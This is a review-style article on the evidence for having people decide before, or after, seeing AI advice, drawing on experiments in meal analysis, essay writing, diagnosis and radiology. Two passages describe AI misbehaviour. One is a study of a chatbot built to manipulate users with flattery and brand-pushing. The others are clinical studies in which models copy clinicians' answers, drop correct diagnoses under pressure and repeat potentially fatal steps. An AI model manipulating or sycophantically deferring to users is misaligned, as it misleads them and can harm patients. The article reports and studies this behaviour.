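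If forcing helped so much on wrong advice, it must have done some harm on right advice. Three quarters of the questions came with right advice, so if $r$ is accuracy on those and $w$ is accuracy on the rest, overall accuracy is $0.75r + 0.25w$. Solving for $r$ gives

$$r_{\text{forcing}} = \frac{57 - 0.25 \times 27}{0.75} = 67\%, \qquad r_{\text{ordinary}} = \frac{56 - 0.25 \times 8}{0.75} = 72\%.$$

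Out of every hundred questions, 25 came with wrong advice and 75 with right advice. People with a forcing design answered about five more of the 25 correctly, and about four fewer of the 75. These figures are approximate because they come from rounded averages, which Buçinca and colleagues had adjusted for differences between people. When both choices had to be right, by the same calculation, people answered 1.5 more questions correctly with wrong advice and 3.5 fewer with right advice.

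Whether forcing improves overall accuracy depends on how often the AI is wrong. If forcing always raised accuracy by 19 points on wrong advice and lowered it by 5 points on right advice, it would help overall only when the AI was wrong more than about 21% of the time. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, overall accuracy would fall by about 2.6 points. This isn't a forecast, because people would probably behave differently with a better AI, and a small error in the 5-point figure would change the threshold a lot. But an organisation with a very accurate AI could do worse than the meal experiment, where gains and losses were roughly equal.

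Even without forcing, overreliance was the smaller problem. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have found the right ingredient 75% of the time. Out of every hundred questions, people with ordinary explanations missed about 16 right answers by following bad advice and about 21 by not following good advice. With the forcing designs, the first figure fell to about 12, but the second rose to about 25.

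It's also impossible to say how much of this came from deciding first. The published averages combine all three forcing designs, and only the update design had people record an answer before seeing the advice. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three, but they could easily have missed a modest difference.

The update design suggests that writing down an answer doesn't always make people stick to it. People using this design first answered without AI, so on the questions where the AI was wrong, they should initially have found the right ingredient about as often as the group with no AI, which did so 49% of the time. If their final answers were close to the 27% average for forcing, they abandoned nearly half of their correct first answers after seeing wrong advice.

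### Who benefits, and who dislikes it

The average ratings in the experiment show only mild dislike of the forcing designs, although designers often hear that people dislike the ones that work best. Buçinca also recalls, in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, that participants disliked the interventions. On five-point scales, people with ordinary explanations gave 3.91 for trust in the AI and 3.78 for wanting to use the system often, while people with forcing designs gave 3.72 and 3.62. Neither difference was significant. People found the forcing designs significantly more complex (2.95 against 2.64), but no more difficult (2.84 against 2.86).

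The stronger evidence is that people who trusted and liked the system less did better when the AI was wrong. But people who trust an AI are more likely to follow its wrong advice whatever the interface looks like, so this correlation doesn't show that a design has to be unpleasant to be effective. Riva, another researcher in the Communications of the ACM article, expects professionals in healthcare or law to put up with more friction than consumers, who usually abandon systems that make them think hard.

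Buçinca and colleagues also used a four-item questionnaire to measure need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, and split people at the median score. People who score high tend to look for more information and process it more deeply, according to earlier work summarised in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*.

| | High, ordinary | High, forcing | Low, ordinary | Low, forcing |
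|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 66% | 68% | 45% | 44% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Followed the AI's wrong ingredient | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Both choices right, AI wrong | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing helped people find the right ingredient, by 21 points among those with a high need for cognition (people who enjoy thinking) and 17 points among those with a low one. When both choices had to be right, only the high group improved significantly. Overall accuracy hardly changed in either group. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing might widen the gap between the two groups. However, they tested the effect within each group, and finding a significant effect in only one doesn't establish that the effect differs between them.

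People who enjoy thinking followed wrong advice more often than people who enjoy it less. With ordinary explanations, they accepted the AI's wrong ingredient 77% of the time, compared with 50% for the other group. But the other group weren't better at resisting wrong advice. They chose a different wrong ingredient 38% of the time, compared with 16% for those who enjoy thinking, so many of them seem to have been struggling with the task itself.

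People with a high need for cognition gained most from forcing, but their trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56 and their wish to use the system often fell from 3.75 to 3.44. Neither rating changed significantly among people with a low need for cognition. Buçinca and colleagues therefore suggest stricter forcing for this group, who might benefit from it and still accept it. They also suggest saving the most effective forms for the few cases where a model predicts that forcing would substantially improve the decision.

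Researchers at Beijing Normal University found a similar link with need for cognition in a larger experiment on people's scepticism towards ChatGPT's answers, according to Communications of the ACM.

### What later experiments found

Researchers have since tried many ways of making people think, most of which don't involve a first answer. *AI help me think but for myself* tested one that comes close. People making investment decisions used one AI that recommended what to do and another, ExtendAI, that built on their own reasons for a decision. Their results were slightly better with ExtendAI, and they found that it fitted better with their own thinking. But the AI that made recommendations gave them more new ideas and took less effort to use. An adviser that builds on a person's own reasoning may be less likely to raise something they haven't considered.

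Other experiments add a forcing step after the AI's output has appeared. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) asked 150 people to plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to manipulate them, for example by flattering them or pushing a brand. A separate program monitored the conversation and could warn them when it detected manipulation. People without warnings followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations, while those who got a simple warning at the time followed 53.7%. Those who got the same warning and had to type a reply followed 63.0%, which wasn't significantly different from either other group.

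Each group had only 30 people, so the experiment doesn't show that having to reply made the warning less effective. It does suggest that requiring more effort doesn't always protect people more. Eighty percent of participants never flagged a manipulative message, even though some of them followed fewer of the recommendations. Those people may simply have become warier of the chatbot. The compliance figures cover only manipulative recommendations, so we can't tell from them whether people also began to reject good ones.

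A partial explanation is a subtler kind of forcing, which shows some of the AI's solution and leaves the person to work out the rest. In earlier research that Poonsiriwong and colleagues summarise, people relied on incorrect answers less with a partial solution than with no explanation, and least with a complete solution.

This makes sense if people use the explanation to check the answer. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also describe five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. A complete solution is easier to check than one with missing steps. Withholding steps makes people work harder, but some of that work goes into figuring out what the AI could have shown them.

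The kind of thinking a prompt asks for also seems to matter. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, 214 people reviewed AI-written plans for five writing tasks and drafts based on those plans. Three of the plans contained a planted error: an incorrect step, a missing step, or unnecessary extra steps. The prompts came only after everyone had seen the plan and the draft and rated how ready both were for use.

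One group then had to say what the AI had assumed in at least one step of the plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group clicked a button to continue. Afterwards, everyone rated the work again and wrote feedback, and the researchers checked whether the feedback mentioned the planted errors.

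People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work significantly less often than those who did the what-if exercise (p = 0.008). They also rejected sound work least often, though the differences weren't significant. Making fewer errors of both kinds would suggest better judgement rather than general suspicion. But people who looked for assumptions didn't do significantly better than the control group on either measure, so this experiment doesn't establish that forcing was better than no forcing. People rated the what-if exercise as more helpful, even though those who did it had the highest rate of overreliance.

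The paper's second analysis, which accounted for differences between people and tasks, contradicts the raw figures. It found that looking for assumptions *reduced* the odds of accurate feedback by 55% relative to the control group (p = 0.002). It also reversed the raw figures' ranking of the four groups, yet the paper calls the two consistent. In the second analysis, people did better on tasks with errors, while in the raw figures they did worse. The second analysis may have accidentally treated inaccurate answers as accurate. If so, people who looked for assumptions did better than the control group, but if the analysis is correct as published, they did worse.

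Nearly all of this evidence is short-term. De Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that researchers have mostly tested forcing within single sessions. The meal experiment, for example, took about 15 minutes.

### More cautious, or better at spotting bad advice?

People can avoid accepting wrong advice by judging it better or by ignoring the AI more often. The meal experiment can distinguish between these because some participants had no AI.

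Suppose forcing only made people ignore the AI on a random share $x$ of the questions, and they answered those as well as the group with no AI did. When the AI was wrong, people with ordinary explanations found the right ingredient 8% of the time. People without AI found it 49% of the time. Accuracy with forcing when the AI was wrong would then be $8 + 41x$ percent. It was actually 27%, so $x$ would have to be about 46%.

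If people had ignored the AI that often at random, their accuracy when it was right would have fallen from 72% to 57%, because without AI they found the right ingredient in only about 40% of those questions. Overall accuracy would have fallen from 56% to about 50%. People with forcing designs actually scored about 67% when the AI was right and 57% overall. The same calculation predicts that they would get both choices right in 28% of all questions, and they did so in 33%. So they ignored the AI more often where doing so helped.

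They may have done this by noticing the AI's mistakes, or by relying on themselves mainly for meals they found easy. The questions where the AI was wrong do seem to have been somewhat easier, because people without AI did better on them than on the rest. Either way, forcing seems to have made people both more selective and more cautious, but the extra caution hurt their performance about as much as the selectivity helped it.

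The AI's mistakes were also unusually easy to see. It always went wrong by failing to recognise an ingredient, and the screen listed the ingredients it had recognised. Someone looking at a plate of rice and vegetables could notice that rice wasn't on the list. A bias in an AI's advice can be much harder to detect because it appears only across many cases. Each recommendation may look reasonable on its own, so thinking harder about one patient won't reveal that the AI treats similar patients differently.

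That may be part of why forcing failed in a 2026 experiment by Vejandla and colleagues on psychiatric violence risk. In 2023, *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* had suggested that delaying advice or having clinicians decide first might promote analytical thinking, but noted that nobody had explored how such strategies might affect decisions in psychiatric care. Vejandla and colleagues tried three forcing designs with 373 people who received biased AI recommendations. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, none of the designs reduced the bias in people's decisions, and the failure was most marked among people with a low need for cognition. *Who Does What?*, a study of the roles people give to language models, notes that some researchers have found that forcing can even make people more inclined to defer to automated advice.

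Changing what the AI tells people may work better in such cases. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022) describes an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health emergency. Without AI, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. But when the biased AI only flagged a feature of the case, without recommending what to do, their decisions stayed unbiased, even though they didn't have to record a first answer, wait or write down a reason.

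## Does the delay help, or the thinking done during it?

Delayed advice could help because people look at the case for longer, or because they use the time to form their own view, which they can then compare with the AI's. The two usually occur together, because someone who has to write down an answer first also spends longer on the case. The meal experiment included both a 30-second wait and a decide-first design, but its published averages don't separate the two effects. The difference matters to designers because a timer is easy to build and works for any task, whereas software that checks whether someone has formed a view has to interpret what they've written.

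### Waits and timers

*A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* (Park, Barber and colleagues, 2019) found that people judged an algorithm's accuracy better when it responded slowly. *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction* (Park, 2020) describes a series of such experiments with simple visual tasks. When the algorithm was slow, people followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less. In interviews, participants said they used the wait to think about the task and to compare their own way of estimating with the algorithm's. So thinking may explain the benefit even in these experiments, which didn't require it.

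A wait can also change what people think of the AI. Efendić and colleagues (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic but not human predictions*, found that people see prediction as hard for humans but easy for algorithms, so they take a slow answer as a sign of care only when it comes from a human. According to *Worth the Wait* (2026), people judge slow algorithmic predictions as less accurate and rely on them less. A delay that lowers trust this way would reduce overreliance without making anyone think harder, and would probably increase underreliance too. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) found that the length of the wait affected how people rated answers from the same language model, but not how much effort or frustration they reported.

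*Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested pauses both before and after advice. When people's trust in the AI was low, they saw an "AI is thinking" message for 10 seconds before its recommendation. This made little difference to their reliance or accuracy. When their trust was high, they had to wait 10 seconds after seeing the recommendation, and their reliance and accuracy both improved. Perhaps people need something to think about during a pause. But the two pauses were used at different levels of trust, so something other than their timing may explain the different results.

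Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, varied only how long people had to decide with the AI's answer already on the screen. In their first experiment, 47 people predicted whether students would pass a class. In eight cases, the researchers reversed a correct AI prediction. People disagreed with these false predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, points out that this effect is barely significant. The researchers also told participants that the AI was 85% accurate, but it was right in only 58% of the test cases.

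In their second experiment, with 479 people, some participants had more time on cases where the AI was unsure. When the AI was both unsure and wrong, people who had 25 seconds were right 37.5% of the time, hardly better than the 36.4% among people who had 18 seconds for every case. Accuracy rose to 43.8% when people with the extra time also saw that the AI's confidence was low. But across all cases, every group, including people who had no AI, scored between 61% and 62%. Collins notes that the groups that followed less of the wrong advice also followed less of the right advice.

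### Making people earn the AI's help

Su and colleagues designed their earn-access experiment to separate the two explanations. People had to write an essay of at least 200 words about the four-day working week, using summaries of four sources, two favourable and two critical. They then checked eight AI-written passages unaided. The passages drew on the same summaries, and four of them contained an error, either misreported evidence or a conclusion the evidence didn't support.

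There were four groups:

- Human only (99 people): no AI during the essay.
- Standard (98 people): a chatbot that would write text on request from the start.
- Earn access (107 people): a chatbot that acted only as a tutor until the person's draft contained a position and a supporting claim, and would then write text.
- Time-matched (94 people): the same tutor, with text-writing set to unlock after as many minutes as it had taken someone in the earn-access group, whatever the person had written by then.

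In the earn-access group, a language model classified the parts of each draft. A complete position filled half of a progress circle, a complete supporting claim filled the other half, and a partial version of either filled a quarter. Su and colleagues tested this classifier on 30 essays with existing labels. It scored 91.5% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed elements and false detections, or 83.6% when each type of element counted equally. The classifier detected whether an argument was present but didn't assess its quality.

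The time-matched group is a yoked control. It should do as well as the earn-access group if only the delay matters, but worse if the benefit depends on people forming a view before the AI starts writing.

| | Human only | Standard | Time-matched | Earn access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | – | 3.4 | 5.4 | 7.7 |
| Share of essay copied from the AI | – | 47% | 25% | 27% |
| Minutes writing | 22.6 | 23.3 | 27.6 | 28.0 |
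| Minutes judging passages | 21.0 | 22.2 | 20.3 | 17.4 |
| Total minutes | 43.6 | 45.5 | 47.9 | 45.4 |
| Errors found and correctly classified | – | 38% | 45% | 44% |

The two delayed groups look almost the same on the essay itself. Both copied much less from the AI than the standard group did and spent over four minutes longer writing. The earn-access group also reported more effort than the standard group (5.2 against 4.5 on a seven-point scale), but not significantly more than the time-matched group. If Su and colleagues had measured engagement only in these ways, a timer would have seemed as good as a requirement to think.

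The earn-access group did send more prompts than the time-matched group (p = 0.005) and judged the passages 2.9 minutes faster (p = 0.039). But overall accuracy didn't differ significantly among the four groups, ranging from 62% to 66%. When people in the earn-access group spotted an error, they identified its type correctly 90% of the time, compared with 78% in the standard group and 84% in the time-matched group. However, having to earn access didn't help them spot more errors. Dividing the last row of the table by these percentages shows that the earn-access and standard groups each spotted about 49% of the errors, and the time-matched group about 53%.

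Their accuracy per minute was significantly higher than the standard group's, but not significantly higher than the time-matched group's (p = 0.29). Su and colleagues suggest that people who had worked out their own position early needed less time to judge the passages later. That explanation doesn't fit the human-only group very well, because they did all the thinking themselves and still took 21 minutes. Fixed pay may have encouraged people who had spent longer on the essay to hurry through the second task, but the time-matched group had spent just as long on the essay and hurried less.

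The number of prompts is also hard to interpret. About 81% of the earn-access group's prompts went to the tutor, or 6.2 per person, compared with 1.5 for the text-writing chatbot. The tutor's instructions forbade it to suggest arguments, evaluate ideas or draft sentences. When one participant asked which strategy was best, it replied that it couldn't decide for them and asked what they noticed in the documents. People may send a tutor more prompts simply because it doesn't answer their questions. The time-matched group had the same tutor, so this doesn't explain why the earn-access group sent more prompts than the time-matched group, but some people may have been asking for help with filling the progress circle.

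### How good was the time-matched comparison?

Only 60 of the 94 people in the time-matched group received the text-writing chatbot before they submitted their essays. When they got it, 38 of them (63%) hadn't yet written a position and a supporting claim, including 16 who hadn't written anything. Waiting doesn't guarantee that people form a view, or at least that they write one down.

The other 34 never received it. Twelve finished before it was due to unlock, and eight had been matched with people who never unlocked it. The remaining 14 missed it because a timer fault stopped the software from carrying out scheduled unlocks after 20 minutes.

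This makes the comparison weaker than it looks. Only 38 of the 94 people (40%) got the full chatbot before meeting the requirement. If that alone explained why the group took 2.9 minutes longer to judge the passages, it would have had to slow each of those 38 people by about seven minutes, on a task that took about 20. More plausibly, the requirement changed how the whole earn-access group worked, for example by making them write down a position early. The time-matched group also saw a progress circle, but it showed someone else's progress.

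The two groups may also have differed from the start, which could explain part of the 2.9-minute difference. Su and colleagues randomly assigned people to the other three groups but recruited the time-matched group later, as a separate sample.

Comparing the earn-access group with the standard group avoids that problem, but the earn-access group had both a delay and a tutor that kept asking them questions. Either could have reduced copying. Separating their effects would require another group with no AI until the unlock, and perhaps one that kept the tutor throughout.

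For some people, the full chatbot may also have come too late to be useful. Fewer than half of those who unlocked it sent it a prompt. One participant unlocked it after 29 minutes and submitted a 218-word essay without using it. The log of that session shows that unlocking it required writing at least 200 words, among other things, although the description of the method doesn't mention a word count. If that rule applied to everyone, most people would have nearly finished their essays before the chatbot would write anything for them.

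### Starting with no AI at all

*Timing Matters* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller experiment in which the early phase had no tutor. Sixty people came up with arguments supporting a health claim, such as that daytime sleepiness raises the risk of certain illnesses. Half could use a language model from the start, while the rest had to save three ideas of their own first.

People who started alone produced 5.6 ideas on average, compared with 3.9 for those who had the AI from the start, though the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.063). Their ideas also overlapped less with the AI's (0.65 against 0.90 on the paper's similarity score). The study's design explains part of the lower overlap, because they wrote at least three ideas before they could see any of the AI's. Their ideas weren't significantly more varied. Qin and colleagues didn't ask participants to consider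 whether the ideas were true.

The people who started alone also felt more strongly that their ideas were their own (5.0 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale) and were more confident in their creativity (5.3 against 4.6). Su and colleagues, however, found no significant difference in ownership between their earn-access and standard groups. Coming up with ideas entirely alone may create a sense of ownership that writing with a tutor doesn't, but the tasks were too different to be sure.

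*Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026) tested 130 people on two well-known brain teasers that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. One group could consult ChatGPT immediately, while another had the option of answering alone first, then answered with ChatGPT available. People without AI got 33% right, those with immediate access 49%, and those offered a first attempt 67%. In that last group, only 38% of the first answers were right, so most of the improvement came after ChatGPT became available.

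People in this experiment saw ChatGPT's answers only if they selected a prompt. The 41 people with immediate access sent 26 prompts in total, so at least 15 of them never asked anything. Those who tried the puzzle first sent twice as many prompts per person. Hussein Keke and colleagues expected people to think harder when they noticed a conflict between their answer and ChatGPT's. But that can't explain the first prompt, because nobody knew what ChatGPT would say until they had sent it. Trying the puzzle may have shown people that it was harder than it looked and made them more willing to ask for help. If so, a first attempt can reduce underreliance as well as overreliance. This experiment couldn't test the effect on overreliance, because ChatGPT's answers were always correct.

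In both experiments, the groups that started alone may have benefited from extra time. Qin and colleagues' participants took about 12 minutes when they started alone and under 10 when they had the AI from the start. In the brain-teaser experiment, the group that started alone saw each question twice.

### The same amount of time in a different order

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, controlled for time by fixing how long each participant had. The 393 participants played city council members deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water contamination it had caused. Each had either 10 or 30 minutes to read seven documents, some irrelevant or untrustworthy, and write an essay explaining their decision. A chatbot that could answer questions about the documents was available in the first third of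 that time, in the last third, throughout, or not at all.

Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a source and each judgement of a source's trustworthiness, and lost points for fabrications, repetition and writing errors.

| Average essay score | AI early | AI throughout | AI late | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |

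When participants had 30 minutes, the early and late groups both had the chatbot for 10 minutes and worked without it for 20. Only the order differed, and the late group, which worked alone first, scored 1.3 points higher. This is probably the best evidence that having time to think isn't enough, because the early group had just as much time without the chatbot but seems to have made less use of it.

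The evidence is still fairly weak. The effect of the chatbot's timing depended on how much time people had (p < 0.001), but with 30 minutes, no two groups' essay scores differed significantly. With 10 minutes, both groups that had the chatbot from the start scored significantly higher than the late group. So the experiment is stronger evidence against late access for people in a hurry than in favor of it for people with plenty of time.

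The measures of engagement are mixed too. Given 30 minutes, people with no AI remembered the main ideas of about 3.0 documents, compared with 2.6 in the late group, 2.2 in the early group and 2.0 in the group that had the chatbot throughout. Only the group that had it throughout scored significantly lower than the no-AI group. The chatbot's timing hardly affected how well people understood facts from the documents or how they rated their own critical thinking. Looking at evidence first doesn't necessarily help people later, either. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), people who practised looking at the evidence first did no better on new claims about eight days afterwards than people who had seen the AI's answer first.

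Zhi and colleagues also counted the arguments in each essay that hadn't appeared in the chatbot's replies. People who started alone included about two more such arguments when they had 30 minutes instead of 10, while people who started with the chatbot included almost no more. This fits the idea that an early answer limits what people think of later. But in the 30-minute groups, people with early or continuous access also saw more arguments from the chatbot than people with late access did, so the count must have left out some arguments they would have thought of anyway.

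Late access made the essays less one-sided, but it didn't raise their scores above what people achieved alone. With 30 minutes, the gap between the number of arguments for and against the offer was 3.4 in the late group and 4.4 without AI (p < 0.05), although both groups made about the same number of arguments. Eight people in the late group had written only arguments against the offer before the chatbot became available. They then added an average of about two in favour, all of which the chatbot had mentioned.

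When people had only 10 minutes, the late group had the chatbot for just over three. In that time they added an average of 0.7 arguments, and 38% described being unable to use the chatbot effectively. Their average score was even lower than that of people who had no AI, though the difference was not significant. An earn-access design could cause the same problem for someone on a deadline, because a slow start would leave them with less time to use the AI or keep them from unlocking it at all.

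## In diagnosis, should the clinician or the AI go first?

Unlike most volunteers in online experiments, doctors know the task and usually have a view of their own. To find out whether it matters if the doctor or the AI goes first, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, studied 70 American doctors, almost all in internal medicine. In an earlier trial with the same written cases, doctors using an ordinary chatbot hadn't done significantly better than doctors without one, and had done worse than the chatbot alone. Everett and colleagues thought a more structured way of working might help, so they gave GPT-4 detailed instructions for going through a case with a doctor.

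Each doctor had an hour for up to six cases. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose a final diagnosis, and suggested up to three next steps. The 27 doctors in the AI-first group pasted the case into the AI and saw its analysis before answering. The 43 in the decide-first group first answered using ordinary references such as PubMed and Google. They then pasted the case and their answers into the AI, read its response, and changed or kept their answers.

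The AI also combined both views in a table that showed whether each diagnosis came from the doctor, the AI or both, with a short critique of each diagnosis. The decide-first group saw this table right after the AI's own analysis, but it was optional for the AI-first group.

The AI-first group averaged 85% and the decide-first group 82%. The 75% score for doctors using only conventional resources comes from the decide-first group's answers before they saw the AI, not from a separate group.

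| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI first, against conventional resources | +9.9 | 4.7 to 15 |
| Decide first, against conventional resources | +6.8 | 4.0 to 9.6 |
| AI first, against decide first | +3.0 | −1.7 to 7.6 |
| The same, final diagnosis and next steps only | +8.9 | 1.1 to 16 |

Overall, the two orders didn't differ significantly (p = 0.22). But the trial was only large enough to reliably detect a difference of about 10 points, so having the AI go first could still be several points better.

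The AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient. These carry only 4 of the 19 marks, while 12 are for listing evidence, so a score of 85% doesn't mean doctors got 85% of the diagnoses right. The 8.9-point difference is less certain than it looks because Everett and colleagues' test treated every case as independent, even though each doctor contributed about four cases and everyone in the same session worked in the same order.

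The AI alone averaged 87%, and doctors working with it didn't beat that in either order. In the decide-first group, marks for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after doctors saw the AI's advice and fell in 12. The trial didn't include planted errors, so it can't show which order better protects doctors from bad advice. That protection would be valuable even to doctors trained in AI. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult an AI with errors planted in three of six cases scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those whose AI was accurate throughout.

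Going first didn't clearly make the doctors in Everett's trial more engaged. Those who went first spent 688 seconds on each case, compared with 631 in the AI-first group, but the difference wasn't significant. Of the 43 who went first, 14 never wrote anything to the AI beyond the case and their answers, compared with 3 of 27 in the AI-first group. All 14 still changed something in their answers after reading the AI's response.

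### When the AI repeats the doctor's answer

The AI had instructions to analyse each case independently before considering what the doctor had written, but the researchers noticed in the transcripts that it didn't seem to be doing this. In a random sample of 29 decide-first cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time. In 29 AI-first cases on the same patients, where the AI hadn't seen a doctor's answers, its list included all three of a decide-first doctor's diagnoses only 3% of the time. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

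This small check wasn't planned in advance and covered only two of the six patients. But the difference is large, and it has a plausible explanation. A language model bases its response on everything in the conversation, so the doctor's answer can still influence it even when it's told to disregard that answer. Everett and colleagues also point out that companies train chatbots on people's ratings, which can reward agreement.

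Copying makes agreement misleading. Suppose that on a yes-or-no question a doctor is right with probability $h$. The AI copies the doctor's answer with probability $c$, and otherwise works out its own, which is right with probability $a$. If the doctor's and AI's own errors are independent, the chance that they're right when they agree is

$$\frac{h\,[c+(1-c)a]}{h\,[c+(1-c)a]+(1-h)\,[c+(1-c)(1-a)]}.$$

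If a doctor is right 70% of the time and an AI is right 85% of the time, an answer they agree on is 93% likely to be right, provided the AI never copies the doctor's answer. If it copies half the time, that falls to 79%, and the AI contradicts the doctor's mistakes only half as often. A doctor who doesn't know about the copying will feel more confident than they should.

A follow-up by some of the same researchers suggests that this happens with many models. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in 21 configurations on 61 published hospital cases. Each model first analysed the case alone, then received it again with either an expert's reasoning or that of a fictional clinician who had missed the correct diagnosis.

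After seeing the expert's reasoning, models listed the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average. Some of that gain must be copying, because the expert's list always contained the right answer. After seeing the misleading reasoning, models listed the correct diagnosis 5.4 points less often on average. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while the rate for Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning did not fall. The researchers also ran GPT-4o on cases from the original trial. The share of its responses that included at least three of the clinician's diagnoses rose from 8.3% to 79.4% when the model had seen those diagnoses.

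Doctors had rated some of the fictional clinician's suggested next steps as potentially fatal. Over 20 runs of each case, GPT-4o repeated 78% of these steps at least once, and Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning repeated 11%.

A model that resists bad suggestions can also reject good ones. GPT-4o always abandoned a wrong diagnosis when a clinician argued for the correct one, but it also gave up a correct diagnosis 97% of the time when the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. GPT-5 with reasoning gave up a correct diagnosis only about 6% of the time but accepted a valid correction only about 27% of the time. Telling the model that the clinician wasn't confident worked better. In the three models that Lopez and colleagues tested this way, it recovered most or all of the accuracy lost to misleading reasoning while keeping the benefit of an expert's input.

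For models that are easily swayed, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the AI's list of diagnoses before telling it anything about the doctor's views. But if the doctor reads that list straight away, the workflow becomes AI-first, and the AI's answer may anchor the doctor instead. A better solution is to hide each side's first answer from the other. The software would send the AI only the facts of the case, store its response while the doctor records an answer, and then show both together. The two answers could then be synthesized in a separate step or combined by a fixed rule.

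Everett's trial didn't test this design, although a few doctors in the decide-first group came close by mistakenly pasting in only the case. Doctors in that group generally got advice that their own answers had influenced, so the groups differed in more than the order of work. They might have scored more than 82% if the AI hadn't seen their answers. Complete separation would be harder in real clinics, because a doctor's early suspicions affect which tests they order and what they write in the notes that the AI reads.

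### Do experts change their minds after answering first?

Imaging allows a cleaner comparison because an AI that analyses only an X-ray can't copy the radiologist's answer. In Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues' *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. The AI estimated how likely each finding was and flagged those it rated at 60% or higher. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's estimates and flags from the start, while the other eight had to record their own findings before they could reveal them.

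| | AI first | Decide first |
|---|---|---|
| Marked a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| – findings that aren't urgent | 76% | 65% |
| – urgent findings | 67% | 65% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Images on which they found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

The rows for when the AI was right or wrong cover only findings on which radiologists seldom disagree, because the correct answer is more reliable for those findings. The decide-first group agreed with the AI less both when it was right and when it was wrong, so they were more independent but not clearly better at telling good advice from bad. If those differences are real and hold for every finding, deciding first would raise accuracy only when the AI was wrong more than a third of the time, and this AI was wrong on 6% of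 findings.

None of the accuracy differences is large compared with the uncertainty in such a small study, and overall accuracy isn't very informative here. Only 7% of the possible findings were present, so a radiologist who marked every finding as absent would have scored 93%, more than either group.

The evidence of anchoring is clearer. Fogliato and colleagues compared findings that the AI rated just above and just below the 60% cutoff for flagging. The two sets should look about equally suspicious on the X-ray, but radiologists in the AI-first group marked 48% of those just above the cutoff and 20% of those just below. In the decide-first group, the figures were 40% and 25%. The flag itself seems to have influenced both groups, but the AI-first group more.

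Radiologists who answered first rarely changed their minds. They revised 70 of 10,560 answers, including about 5% of those on which they disagreed with the AI. They rated the AI much lower for helping them work quickly (2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2 in the AI-first group), although both groups spent about 190 seconds on each image. When they marked a finding that the AI hadn't flagged, they said they would ask a colleague for a second opinion 6% of the time, compared with 11% in the AI-first group. This is disappointing because the design was meant to make people think again when they disagreed with the AI.

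A small experiment on rare hormonal diseases found the opposite pattern. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) had five junior specialists diagnose 82 cases alone, then revise their answers after seeing the AI's answers. Another three junior specialists and three trainee doctors had the AI from the start. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the doctors who answered first had a much stronger tendency to be right and wrong on the same cases as the AI. Their correlations with the AI's correctness ranged from 0.72 to 0.88, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 for those who had the AI from the start.

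The researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to the two orders, and the groups were tiny, so individual habits could explain the difference. It could also arise because people hold on to a first answer when they're confident in it. Junior specialists working alone got 35% of these cases right, compared with 57% for the AI, so they had good reason to defer to it. When the AI helped them reconsider, each specialist corrected between 35% and 47% of their wrong diagnoses. The veterinary radiologists, by contrast, typically had nine years' experience and were doing a familiar job.

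Radiology trainees seem to fall somewhere in between. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, ten of them read mammograms (breast X-rays) alone and then again with AI. They changed their rating of how suspicious a breast looked in 9.7% of readings. Of the cases that a panel of experts judged suspicious (not confirmed cancers), the trainees identified 72.0% alone and 82.3% with AI. There was no AI-first group, so the experiment can't show whether the order mattered.

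### Second reader or concurrent reader?

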